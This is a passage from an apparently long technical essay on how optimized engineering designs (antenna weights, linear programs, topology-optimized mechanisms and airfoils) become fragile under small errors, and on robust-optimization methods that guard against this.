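Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe an even more fragile optimum in an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, with radii from a tenth of a wavelength to four wavelengths. Each ring has its own pattern of sensitivity to waves from different directions, and an amplifier multiplies its signal by a weight, which may be negative. At an angle θ above the plane of the rings, the response of the whole antenna is

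D(θ) = x₁D₁(θ) + x₂D₂(θ) + … + x₄₀D₄₀(θ)

where D_j is the response of ring j and x_j its weight. The response has to stay between 0.9 and 1 for angles from 77° to 90°. Within that limit, the designer wants the smallest possible sidelobe level, which is the largest response between 0° and 70°, where the antenna should pick up as little as possible. Because the response is a weighted sum of the design variables, this is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear.

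The optimum has a sidelobe level of 0.018, far below the response of about 1 in the wanted directions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas with a random error of up to 0.1% in each weight. The antennas' sidelobe levels ranged from 97 to 536, and the response in the wanted directions missed its limits by up to 1,338. With errors of up to 2%, the sidelobe levels ranged from 2,469 to 11,552.

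If each weight is off by at most 0.1%, the response can change by at most a thousandth of the sum of the absolute values of its 40 terms. For the response to change by 536, those absolute values must add up to at least 536,000 in some direction. The sidelobe level of 0.018 is what remains after these enormous positive and negative terms cancel almost exactly. The problem neither limits nor penalizes large weights, so the optimizer could use very large ones for a tiny gain in the objective.

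The same problem occurred with a different measure of quality. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski minimized the average squared distance between the antenna's response and an ideal one. For the optimal design, the distance was 0.014 without errors but rose to between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1%. A robust design for the same objective had a distance of 0.025, which stayed the same even with errors of 2%.

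### The robust form of a linear constraint

Take a single linear constraint:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_nx_n ≤ b

Suppose each coefficient a_j may differ from its nominal value by up to δ_j. The same method covers errors in the design variables, because only the product a_jx_j enters the constraint. An amplifier that is 0.1% too strong has the same effect as a coefficient 0.1% too large.

The interval form assumes that every coefficient errs in the harmful direction by the full amount. The error in term j then adds δ_j|x_j|, and the robust constraint is:

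Σ a_jx_j + Σ δ_j|x_j| ≤ b

Soyster considered this case as early as 1973. The added term penalizes large variables, so it discourages the antenna's huge cancelling weights.

If the errors are random and independent, they are very unlikely to be harmful all at once. The ellipsoidal form uses this. Let σ_j be the standard deviation of the error in a_j. The error in the whole sum then has a standard deviation of √(Σ σ_j²x_j²), and the engineer reserves a chosen number Ω of these standard deviations:

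Σ a_jx_j + Ω√(Σ σ_j²x_j²) ≤ b

This is the same as requiring the original constraint to hold for every set of coefficients in an ellipsoid around the nominal ones, where Ω sets the ellipsoid's size. For normally distributed errors, the probability of violating the constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2). An Ω of 5.24 makes this bound about one in a million.

The ellipsoidal form requires a smaller margin than the interval form, and the difference grows with the number of terms. With 40 terms of equal size and errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the interval form requires a margin of 40, while the ellipsoidal form with Ω = 5.24 requires about 19. With 1,000 such terms, the margins are 1,000 and about 96.

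Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned the antenna both ways for weight errors of 0.1%. The table gives the sidelobe levels, with ranges over 100 simulated antennas for the cases with errors.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97–536 | 2,469–11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal robust | 0.065 | 0.0653–0.0657 | 0.0657–0.0712 |
| Interval robust | 0.110 | 0.1095–0.1099 | 0.1077–0.1151 |

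Both robust designs still performed well under errors 20 times larger than those they were meant for, although the ellipsoidal one then missed the limits in the wanted directions by up to 0.009. In theory, its sidelobe level of 0.065 is 3.6 times that of the ordinary optimum, but the ordinary optimum reaches its lower level only with amplifiers far more accurate than 0.1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the ellipsoidal form is suitable only if there are strong reasons to think the errors are random and extreme ones are rare. If one faulty instrument set all 40 amplifiers, the errors could line up in a way that only the interval form allows for.

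### Ninety linear programs

The trusses and the antenna could be unusual cases. To find out how common such fragility is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs that developers use to test their software. Some of the problems come from real applications.

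One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Its constraint 372, which is active at the optimum, requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the coefficients are numbers like 8.598819, which probably describe a technical process. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski assumed that such numbers are accurate to three or four digits at best. They treated one coefficient, which is exactly 1, as certain.

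If the uncertain coefficients are off by up to 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 104.9, about 450% of the required value. In simulations with random errors of this size, the constraint failed half the time, as expected with no margin. In 18% of the samples, the shortfall exceeded 150% of the required value.

The 2002 paper gives the same 450% and 18% but mistakenly attributes them to errors of 0.01%. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, returns to 0.1% and prints the values of the variables at the optimum, which show that 0.1% is correct. At those values, the certain term contributes about 104,958 to the sum, and the uncertain terms subtract about 104,935. Errors of 0.1% in the uncertain terms could therefore cause a shortfall of 104.9, which is the one the book reports. Errors of 0.01% could cause a shortfall of only about 10.5, or 45% of the required value.

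As in the antenna, the values nearly cancel. Two amounts of about 105,000 leave a difference of 23, so a small relative error in either one is large compared with the difference. For the same reason, the percentages can make a violation look worse than it is. The 450% shortfall here is also 0.1% of the total amount involved, and how much that matters depends on what the constraint represents.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested all 90 problems in the collection with errors of 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients. They treated a coefficient in an inequality as uncertain unless it was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. In 13 problems, the ordinary optimum violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, and in six of these by more than 100%. The largest violation, 210,000%, occurred in PILOT4. It must have come from a constraint other than number 372, because errors of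 this size can violate that one by at most 45%.

Robust solutions removed these violations and worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem, even when they protected against errors of 0.1%. As with the pyramids, the original optima must have been only slightly better than safer solutions. In the other 77 problems, the optima did not break any constraint by more than 50%, so a design or plan at its limits is not always this fragile.

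### The price of robustness and the choice of the set

The price of robustness is how much worse the objective gets when a robust solution replaces the ordinary optimum. Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate it with a drug company that has a $100,000 budget and can extract the same active agent from two raw materials. The agent costs $10,000 per gram from the first material and $9,995 from the second, but the agent content varies by 0.5% in the first and 2% in the second.

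The ordinary optimum is to buy only the second material, which yields a profit of $8,820 if the content is exactly as stated. If the content is 2% lower, the company has to produce less, and the profit falls by 21% to $6,929. The robust solution is to buy only the first material, which guarantees $8,295, about 6% less than the ordinary optimum's stated profit. The ordinary optimum saves 0.05% on the cost of the agent but has four times the variability, because the problem was formulated without variability.

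Soyster's interval form protects against every coefficient being wrong at once, which can make the objective much worse. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim proposed a way to adjust this loss. The engineer chooses a number Γ for each constraint, and the solution must satisfy the constraint no matter which of its uncertain coefficients change, as long as at most Γ of them do. Setting Γ to 0 gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's form. The robust problem remains a linear program, whereas the ellipsoidal form introduces a square root.

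If more than Γ coefficients change, the constraint may still hold, since some errors are small and others help. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. With 1,000 uncertain coefficients, protecting against 96 changes keeps this probability below 1%. In constraint 372 of PILOT4, two uncertain terms account for about three quarters of the worst possible shortfall, so at that solution even Γ = 2 would reserve most of the margin needed for the worst case.

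In all of these methods, someone has to choose the uncertainty set by setting r, Ω, Γ or the ranges of the coefficients. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski concede that the ellipsoid is a somewhat arbitrary choice, made largely because more complicated sets can make the robust problem too hard to solve. The multi-load pyramids show that the choice of set can affect the cost substantially.

A robust solution is also an optimum, and it tends to have no margin at the edge of the uncertainty set. Under its robust plan, the drug company buys exactly as much raw material as it needs if the agent content is 0.5% below the stated value. If the content is 0.6% below, the company again has too little. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data lie within the set.

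Ben-Tal and colleagues describe two ways to protect a design against data outside the set it was made to withstand. One is to enlarge the set, much as engineers make the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker to allow for errors in the model and rare conditions. The other is to require that any violation of the design's constraints grow no faster than a chosen rate as the data move further from the set. An engineer who knows the probabilities can instead limit the chance of failure directly, though Ben-Tal and colleagues note that these are often unknown.

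Optimizing a truss for a larger set of loads does not account for requirements the model leaves out, such as a limit on buckling. A truss could be calculated to be stiff under every load in the ellipsoid and still have compressed bars so slender that they would buckle under the design load.

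## Topology-optimized parts made slightly too thin or too thick

In the truss problem, the computer divides material among straight bars between fixed points. In topology optimization, it instead chooses which small pieces of a region should contain material, so the part can have any outline and any number of holes. Engineers use the method for brackets, small mechanisms, heat sinks and optical devices. With this freedom, the optimizer can produce details that work in the calculation but that nobody can make, or a part that may stop working if the manufacturing process removes slightly too much or too little material.

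### From a grid of elements to a shape

In the density-based form of the method, the engineer defines the region the part may occupy, sets its supports and loads, and divides it into a grid of small elements, usually squares or cubes. Each element e has a density ρ_e between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A finite-element analysis then calculates how the grid deforms, treating each element as a simple piece of material joined to its neighbours at its corners, the nodes of the grid.

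A finished part needs every element to be either solid or empty, but efficient algorithms need variables that change smoothly, so the densities may take any value in between. To discourage intermediate values, the method makes them inefficient. The stiffness of an element is

E(ρ_e) = E_min + ρ_e^p (E_0 − E_min)

where E_0 is the stiffness of the solid material, E_min is a tiny stiffness that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material, and p is usually 3. An element at half density uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. Two such elements use as much material as one solid element and together supply a quarter of its stiffness, so it usually pays to fill one and empty the other.

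To design a stiff part, the engineer minimizes compliance with a limit on the total volume of material:

minimize fᵀu subject to Σ v_e ρ_e ≤ V and 0 ≤ ρ_e ≤ 1

Here f lists the loads, u the movements of the nodes, and v_e is the volume of element e. Extra material never makes the part less stiff, so the optimizer always uses the whole allowed volume V. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, note that the penalty on intermediate densities works only if something limits the volume.

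With no further steps, the layout depends on the grid. A finer grid can give a different design with more and thinner members. Checkerboards of alternating solid and empty elements can also appear, because the analysis overestimates their stiffness. A filter suppresses both effects by replacing each density with a weighted average of the densities within a radius R:

ρ̃_e = Σ w_i v_i ρ_i / Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = R − (distance from e to i)

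The averaging leaves a grey band along every edge. A projection then pushes the filtered densities towards 0 or 1:

ρ̄_e = [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(ρ̃_e − η))] / [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(1 − η))]

The number η is a threshold and β sets how sharp it is. When β is large, densities above η become almost solid and densities below it almost empty. This formula comes from *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund, 2011).

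The program analyses the part, calculates how a small change in each density would affect the objective, and adjusts all the densities slightly. It usually repeats this cycle hundreds of times, raising β along the way.

### Hinges with no width

Members in the finished layout tend to be only as wide as the assumed load requires. Jansen, Lombaert and colleagues observe in *Robust topology optimization accounting for misplacement of material* that topology optimization often leads to slender structures, which are sensitive to misplaced or misaligned material. Slender members are also the most likely to buckle.

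The problem is worse in compliant mechanisms, one-piece devices that transmit movement by bending. An example is a gripper whose jaws close when something pushes on its other end. The objective is to move the jaws as far as possible, and any resistance to bending reduces that movement, so the ideal joint would transmit force and turn freely.

The finite-element grid makes such a joint possible because two solid elements that touch only at a corner share a node. In the analysis, this node transmits force between the elements and lets them rotate about it. In a real part, they would meet only at a point, with no material joining them. Sigmund (2009), in *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization*, attributes these one-node hinges to errors in the finite-element model. He reports that none of the many methods researchers had tried for removing them was systematic, efficient and independent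 of the grid.

The optimization problem leaves out the requirement that a connection have some width. Adding more loads, the remedy for fragile trusses, does not add this requirement, because the program would analyse each new load with the same faulty model of the hinge.

Designers usually replaced each one-node hinge by hand with a slender strip, whose width then became critical. Sigmund shows this with an inverter, a mechanism whose output moves in the opposite direction to its input. The mechanism falls into separate pieces if manufacturing removes so much material that the hinges disappear, but the hinges are too thick to bend if too little is removed.

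He also gives a real example, an optical waveguide that his colleagues made for a professor's retirement celebration. The electron beam that drew the pattern was out of focus, so every hole came out too large and many small features merged. The device was useless, and nobody tested its optical performance.

### Optimizing the manufacturing errors as well

Sigmund's remedy is to include these errors in the problem. Etching for too long removes a thin layer from every edge, which gives an eroded version of the part. Etching too briefly leaves an extra layer and gives a dilated version. The program analyses both, together with the intermediate version between them, and judges the layout by whichever performs worst:

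minimize max( f(eroded), f(intermediate), f(dilated) )

A one-node hinge disappears under erosion, and the mechanism falls apart. A design with such a hinge therefore performs so poorly in the worst case that it can't be optimal, even though no constraint forbids the hinge.

The 2011 formulation produces all three versions by applying different thresholds to the same filtered densities, typically 0.3 for the dilated version, 0.5 for the intermediate one and 0.7 for the eroded one. Suppose a simplified filter averages evenly over 1 mm on either side of a point. Across the edge of a wide bar, the filtered density rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 2 mm, so a threshold of 0.7 moves the edge 0.4 mm inwards and a threshold of 0.3 moves it 0.4 mm outwards. A bar 5 mm wide becomes 4.2 mm wide when eroded and 5.8 mm when dilated. In a bar less than 1.4 mm wide, the filtered density never reaches 0.7,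 so the bar is missing from the eroded version. If the part needs that bar, the optimizer has to make it wider.

For a part that only has to be stiff, the eroded version is always the worst of the three, so the method in effect optimizes only that version. In one of Sigmund's test beams, erosion reduced the share of the region filled with material from 50% to 37% and raised the compliance by 32%. A mechanism, however, performs worse if it is made either too thin or too thick.

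### A flaw in the robust problem

Sigmund's first robust inverter avoided the hinges but had a new defect. The table shows how far the output moved in three formulations with the same grid and filter. Larger numbers are better.

| What the program optimized | Eroded | Intermediate | Dilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all three versions | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| Sum of all three versions | 2.09 | 2.24 | 1.78 |
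| Worst of the eroded and intermediate versions | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.51 |

In the first row, the intermediate version performed better than the other two, so it had slack. It was the only version with a volume limit. The optimizer put grey, checkerboard-like patches into it, which erosion removed and dilation turned solid. The patches stiffened the dilated version without affecting the eroded one, and the dilated version filled 52% of the region, although the limit on the intermediate version was 30%. The intermediate version, which was meant for production, was partly grey and could not be made.

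A volume limit on the dilated version might have prevented this, but Sigmund considered the right value hard to choose. He left the dilated version out instead, which removed the patches but also the protection against parts that come out too thick. With a filter of twice the radius, the two optimized versions moved the output by 1.69 and the dilated version by only 0.73.

His solution was to manufacture a shape halfway between the two optimized versions. The blueprint is the intermediate version eroded by half the filter radius, so making the part slightly too thin or too thick moves it towards a shape the program has already checked.

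Sigmund tested this on a gripper. Ordinary optimization gave a jaw movement of 0.97, while the eroded and dilated versions in the robust optimization both reached 0.81, or 16% less. The blueprint moved the jaws by 0.94, but eroding it gave 0.86 and dilating it gave 0.75. The last two should have been about 0.81, and he attributes the difference to the coarse grid, on which a small round filter has a ragged edge.

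The 16% overstates how much performance is lost by making the design robust, because the ordinary design can't reach 0.97 in practice. It relies on hinges that nobody can make, much as the antenna's lowest sidelobe level required impossibly accurate amplifiers.

The method also takes more computing time, because the program has to analyse each version separately. *Robust topology optimisation of microstructural details without length scale separation* (Alexandersen and Lazarov, 2014) reports that solving the structural equations can take more than 99% of the total computing time. Two versions therefore take roughly twice as long as one, and three versions roughly three times as long, unless the computer analyses them in parallel.

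### Stress limits throughout the part

An optimization problem that constrains only volume does not limit stress. An engineer can add a stress limit for each element, but the optimum may then have very many active constraints. When the goal is to minimize weight and stress is the main constraint, much of the part ends up near the stress limit, as in a fully stressed design. A small loss of thickness can then push a large area over the limit.

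The stress limits therefore have to hold for the part as made. *Topology optimization of compliant mechanisms with stress constraints and manufacturing error robustness* (Assis da Silva, Beck and Sigmund, 2019) combined stress limits with tolerance to manufacturing error for mechanisms in which bending concentrates stress at the hinges. In 2021, the same researchers and Niels Aage extended manufacturing-tolerant design to three-dimensional parts with hundreds of millions of local stress constraints.

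### Random loads and uncertain probabilities

Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, argue that methods that optimize for the worst case often give poor nominal performance to guard against an unlikely event. If the engineer knows how probable the loads and errors are, the program can instead minimize an average or limit the scatter.

Feng, Zhang and Khandelwal (2025), in *Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties*, optimized rubber-like structures that deform a great deal, treating the loads, material properties and geometry as random, separately or together. To reduce computing time, they estimated the effect of the randomness from small changes around the nominal case and derived exact formulas for the gradients, which earlier work had calculated by slow numerical differencing.

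The robust designs were less sensitive than the ordinary ones to the variations they were designed for. The ordinary optimum could also be unstable if the problem contained no stability constraint, and the five-bar truss had a similar weakness. Randomness that broke the problem's symmetry, such as a sideways component in a vertical load, led to more stable designs.

An average is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it, and engineers often estimate those from a few measurements. Dapogny and colleagues therefore let the probabilities vary too:

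minimize over designs h: the largest average of C(h, ξ) over all probability distributions Q in a set 𝒜

C is the cost of the design when the uncertain quantities take the values ξ, and 𝒜 contains the distributions close to the measured one. One way to define closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose an engineer measures ten loads, gives each a probability of one tenth, and allows a mean squared shift of up to 1 kN². All ten loads may then shift by 1 kN, or one may shift by about 3.2 kN while the other nine stay the same. The distributions in 𝒜 can include loads that nobody measured, but the further a load lies from the measurements, the less probability it can receive.

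Searching for the worst distribution for every new design would take a lot of computing. Dapogny and colleagues used convex duality, which replaces the inner maximization with an equivalent minimization, to combine the two nested searches into one with a few extra variables. The engineer still has to choose the size of the set of distributions, as with the load sets for trusses.

### A penalty on sensitive spots

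Another approach takes less computation and uses neither eroded versions nor probabilities. It penalizes designs whose performance depends heavily on the material in one small spot. Sigmund introduced the method in 2026, and Junpeng Wang, Aage and Sigmund then analysed it that August in *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization*.

Let Φ be the objective, A the area of the region and A_e the area of element e. The sensitivity of the design to material at that element is

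ψ_e = (A/A_e) dΦ/dρ_e

Suppose that manufacturing errors may add or remove material up to a fraction κ of the region's area. For small errors, the most harmful choice is to concentrate all of them on the element with the largest sensitivity, which worsens the objective by κ times the largest |ψ_e|. The program therefore minimizes

Φ + κΨ, where Ψ = (Σ |ψ_e|³²)^(1/32)

The high power makes Ψ a smooth approximation of the largest |ψ_e|. Wang and colleagues used this to show that the method, which began as a rule of thumb, approximates worst-case optimization with κ as the size of the error.

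A single element can't lose more material than it contains, so they spread the changes over multiple elements, removing or adding material at the most sensitive ones first until they reached the allowed total. On the two-dimensional inverter's grid of 80,000 elements, a κ of 0.05% corresponds to 40 solid elements. The penalized designs lost less performance than the ordinary ones in every test. Their loss also stayed below the predicted maximum when the error was no larger than the κ used in the design.

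The penalty made the inverter's narrowest link about seven elements wide instead of three. In larger three-dimensional examples, it had the following effects.

| Part | κ | Loss of nominal performance | Reduction in peak stress | Hours of computing, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped beam | 0.5% | 9% | 52% | 0.73, 1.13 |
| Inverter | 0.1% | 9% | No steady change | 1.12, 1.50 |
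| Gripper | 0.05% | 22% | 47% | 29.4, 43.1 |
| Aircraft-engine bracket | 0.05% | 13% | 31% | 7.1, 11.9 |
| Porous tooth | 0.05% | 4% | 34% | 36.6, 65.9 |

The bracket's figures are for the load case that governs its design. Computing time increases by about a third to four fifths. The increase is this small because the program solves one or two more sets of equations with the same stiffness matrix, whereas an eroded or dilated version has its own matrix. At very large scale, the links in an eroded mechanism may also be so thin that its equations become hard to solve.

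The gripper lost the most performance, probably because its wider hinges resist bending. Sigmund's original study found that optimizing the three versions together gave somewhat more robust mechanisms than the penalty did, especially under strong erosion. The penalty uses an approximation for small errors, while the three-version method analyses the eroded part itself.

Neither method covers every manufacturing error. Erosion and dilation represent the same error along every edge, but real errors vary from place to place. According to Wang and colleagues, allowing for this variation may lead to much the same designs for stiff parts and compliant mechanisms. The variation can matter far more in devices that vibrate or guide waves, where a local error may shift or suppress a resonance.

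### Between the computed shape and the finished part

Many of these defects never reach a finished product, because engineers rarely build the computed shape unchanged. Lazarov and colleagues write that people often treat the optimized layout as a concept, which a designer reworks before sending it to the manufacturer. Altair's design software guide, *Optimization Problem Setup*, explains that the global stress limit in a topology optimization does not target local stress concentrations. It recommends dealing with these afterwards by optimizing the part's dimensions and outline.

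A second analysis can also show that a part is better than the first suggested. Wang and colleagues redrew their two-dimensional beam and inverter with smooth outlines and reanalysed them on grids fitted to those outlines. The objective changed by less than 3% for the beam and less than 1% for the inverter, and peak stresses were consistently lower than on the original square grid.

Reworking the layout after optimization is a good safeguard against one-node hinges, which a designer can see on the screen. It is less reliable for a member that is wide enough as designed but too narrow if the part comes out slightly thin, unless someone also analyses the thinner part. Lazarov and colleagues warn that later changes can, in many cases, completely destroy the optimality of the solution.

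The designer's rework matters least in electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns on a chip. The beam exposes a coating point by point, and scattering spreads the exposure to neighbouring points, much as the filter averages densities. With one common type of coating, a solvent then removes every area whose exposure exceeds a threshold, as in the projection. Lazarov and colleagues point out that the computed densities can therefore serve as exposure times without being redrawn. If the developing step is too strong or too weak, the real threshold shifts and the pattern comes out eroded or dilated, as in the calculation.

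## Airfoils optimized for a single speed

If a program shapes an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, for the least drag at one speed, the drag may be much higher at slightly different speeds. This can happen even when the airfoil satisfies every design constraint with margin.

This is consistent with the insulation example, where the optimum tolerated small errors because the cost curve was flat at its lowest point. Similarly, a slight change in the shape of a least-drag airfoil hardly affects its drag at the design speed. But the optimization does not make the drag flat with respect to speed, because speed is not a design variable.

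### Drag near the speed of sound

The Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so at Mach 0.74 some of it can exceed the speed of sound even though the aircraft does not. This pocket of supersonic air usually ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock wastes energy, which adds drag. As the aircraft flies faster, the shock gets stronger and the drag climbs steeply. The shock also moves along the wing, so a shape that weakens it at one speed may not work at another.

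Engineers compare airfoils by their lift and drag coefficients, C_L and C_D. These are the lift and drag divided by the wing's area and by ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the air and V is the speed. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so a designer usually fixes C_L and minimizes C_D. For each shape, an optimization program finds the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that gives the required lift.

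### A bump for every condition

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil he had designed for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. Daedalus flew far too slowly for shock waves to form. On its wing, the smooth layer of air next to the surface separates, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble of stagnant air underneath. Mixing at the back of the bubble causes drag.

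With only the lift fixed, the program produced an airfoil too thin to build, so after several attempts Drela settled on also fixing the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and rear edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch. The program then reduced the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. Drela gives the reduction as 13%, but the drag coefficients he prints work out to 16%.

It did so by raising a bump that filled the bubble. When the lift coefficient changes, the bubble moves away from the bump. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble than before. At higher lift, the air became turbulent too early, which increased friction and soon led to a stall. Drela repeated the optimization with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free shape variables. As he added variables, drag at the design condition fell, but the range of lift over which drag improved narrowed until it had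 almost vanished.

The aircraft needed to fly at lift coefficients from about 1.0 to 1.5. For a fixed weight, the lower value corresponds to a speed 22% higher. Using both ends of the range is called two-point optimization, the simplest form of multi-point optimization, and Drela minimized a weighted average:

⅓ C_D(at C_L = 1.0) + ⅔ C_D(at C_L = 1.5)

The new airfoil had two bumps, one for each condition, and in practice it was still worse than the original. Drela then used six conditions, from 0.8 to 1.6, and got six bumps. Drag was still higher between the conditions than at them, but by much less. He thought that not even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen this "rather silly" solution. Apart from the bumps, the airfoil seemed slightly better than the original in the lower part of the range, but it had curves that would be hard to build into a human-powered aircraft.

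He found a milder version of the problem near the speed of sound. Starting from the RAE 2822, a well-known test airfoil, he minimized drag at Mach 0.74. When he fixed the thickness at one point, drag fell 40%, but the wing became thinner where the main structural beam sits. He replaced that constraint with a limit on the average strain from bending. The drag coefficient then fell 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared because a slight bump halfway along the top slowed the supersonic air gradually. At lower speeds, the flattened surface ahead of the bump produced a strong shock and considerably more drag than before. A strong shock also formed beyond the bump at higher speeds.

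When the optimization also included Mach 0.68, the airfoil had two bumps and was no better than the original above Mach 0.74. When it included four conditions between Mach 0.68 and 0.76, the airfoil had four very slight bumps, and Drela considered it an attractive improvement over the original. Its drag began to rise steeply at a higher speed, though the underside had a hollow near the front and the rear edge was rather thin.

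### How many conditions are enough

Drela advises increasing the number of conditions in proportion to the number of shape variables. His shape variables controlled waves along the surface, and the kth wave had k half-waves from front to back. Doubling the number of variables therefore halves the width of the smallest bump, so the conditions must be about twice as close together to leave no room for bumps between them. Each condition needs its own flow calculation, so this soon requires a lot of computation.

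Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the advice into a theorem. Suppose that an airfoil has m shape variables and minimizes a weighted sum of the drag at r Mach numbers. Let g_i be the gradient of the drag at Mach number i with respect to the shape. At the optimum, the gradients balance:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_r g_r = 0

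Each gradient is therefore a combination of the others, and together they span at most r − 1 directions. If r is no larger than m, some change of shape is perpendicular to all of them. A small step t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t². At another Mach number, the drag generally changes in proportion to t, so a small step with the right sign reduces drag there while barely changing it at the sampled Mach numbers. To rule this out, the engineer needs at least m + 1 conditions.

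With 20 variables and four Mach numbers, the gradients span at most three directions, so the shape can change in at least 17 others with almost no effect on the objective. The five-bar truss had the same weakness, because its nodes could move in directions that no bar resisted. The theorem does not establish how much drag the airfoil could have saved at the other speeds, or that m + 1 conditions are always enough. Drela's airfoil was useful with only four conditions, far fewer than m + 1.

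### Expected drag over a range

Engineers had known about the problem since at least 1977. As Padula and Li, in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, recount, Hicks and Vanderplaats minimized an airfoil's drag at Mach 0.75 in that year and found that it rose at Mach 0.70. Around 2001, a group at NASA's Langley Research Center replaced the drag at chosen speeds with the expected drag over the whole range:

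minimize ∫ C_D(D, M) p(M) dM subject to C_L = the required lift at every M

Here D lists the shape variables, M is the Mach number, and p(M) is its probability density. Huyse (2001) emphasizes in *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty* that the formula automatically gives likely speeds more influence, whereas the designer chooses the weights in a multi-point objective.

A computer still has to estimate the integral from a limited number of speeds. If all speeds from Mach 0.7 to 0.8 are equally likely, and the program uses four evenly spaced ones, the standard trapezoid rule gives

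⅙ C_D(0.700) + ⅓ C_D(0.733) + ⅓ C_D(0.767) + ⅙ C_D(0.800)

This is an ordinary four-point objective, and a program can exploit the gaps between its points in the same way. Huyse and Lewis therefore changed the Mach numbers at random before each optimization step, so that a bump made for one set of speeds would bring no lasting benefit.

Li and colleagues tested this on the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical airfoil, with 20 shape variables and a lift coefficient of 0.4. They compared three methods. One minimized the four-point sum above with fixed Mach numbers, and another minimized expected drag with changing Mach numbers. In the third, their own profile method, each step aimed to reduce drag at all four fixed speeds by about the same percentage. The table shows how much less drag each design had than the original airfoil, measured at 24 Mach numbers across the range.

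| Method | Largest reduction | Smallest reduction | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed Mach numbers | 89.4% | 46.2% | 81.1% |
| Expected drag, changing Mach numbers | 89.4% | 49.6% | 82.6% |
| Profile method | 82.7% | 1.4% | 69.7% |

The reductions are so large partly because the NACA 0012 is a poor airfoil for these speeds. The calculations also left out the viscosity of air, and Li and colleagues warn that the resulting shapes may be somewhat unrealistic.

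Optimizing at four fixed Mach numbers produced dips in the drag curve at those speeds, while changing the Mach numbers during the optimization did not. On average, though, the expected-drag design had only about 8% less drag than the four-point one. The four-point design's drag curve was still smooth after 25 steps, and the dips formed only in the last few steps, so stopping early would have avoided them.

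Padula and Li then compared several versions of these methods in a single program. They limited each step to a predicted drag reduction of 3% or 4% and chose the smallest shape change that would achieve it. With these limits, fixed and random Mach numbers gave nearly the same results. Designs based on four fixed speeds and on 21, which is one more than the number of shape variables, had very similar drag curves. Ten steps with 21 speeds took as much computing as 50 steps with four.

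Adding a few conditions to the objective therefore tends to move the problem into the gaps between them, much as it does when designers fit a product to a published test. Narrower gaps do less harm, and Drela's four-condition airfoil was good even with gaps. Averaging over the whole range removes the gaps if the sampled conditions are closely spaced or keep changing. Restricting the shape by using fewer variables, limiting its curvature or taking small steps also leaves less room for narrow bumps. Drela points out that nobody knows the right number of variables in advance, and that too few may exclude a much better airfoil.

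### The cost at the best speed

The true optimum for a single speed has the least possible drag at that speed, so an airfoil designed for a whole range of speeds may have to accept more drag there. In the NASA comparison, the expected-drag design matched the four-point design's largest drag reduction, and its smallest and average reductions were greater. These figures do not separate out the four sampled speeds, where the four-point design's drag dipped and may have been lower than the expected-drag design's.

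When Li and colleagues ran the profile method at a lift coefficient of 0.2, the new airfoil had slightly more drag than the original around Mach 0.73. The original airfoil's drag dipped at about that speed, just before rising steeply. In the new airfoil, the dip moved to about Mach 0.78.

An airfoil with a smooth drag curve can also have more drag at every speed than one whose curve has dips. At a lift coefficient of 0.4, the profile method's airfoil had no dips, but its drag was higher than the four-point design's throughout the range, by about 60% on average. The method stopped when it could find no small change that reduced drag at all four speeds at once, although much better shapes existed that would have required larger changes. Engineers therefore need to compare whole drag curves, not just check them for dips.

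*Robust Airfoil Optimization in High Resolution Design Space* (Li and Padula, 2003), a later study with viscous flow and many shape variables, reports that its method equalled or improved on advanced airfoils from experienced designers. This is Li and Padula's own assessment, but those airfoils were a harder starting point than the NACA 0012.

### Worst cases and learned models

Some recent work replaces the average with the worst case. *ShapeBench* (2026), a collection of test problems for aerodynamic optimization, includes a wing whose robust objective is its lowest lift-to-drag ratio over a list of flight conditions. Li and colleagues had already shown that, under certain technical conditions, minimizing the worst weighted drag over a fixed list gives the same designs as minimizing an average with suitable weights. A short list therefore leaves the same gaps with either objective. The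 *ShapeBench* wing has less room for bumps at its root, where the program must choose one of five standard airfoils.

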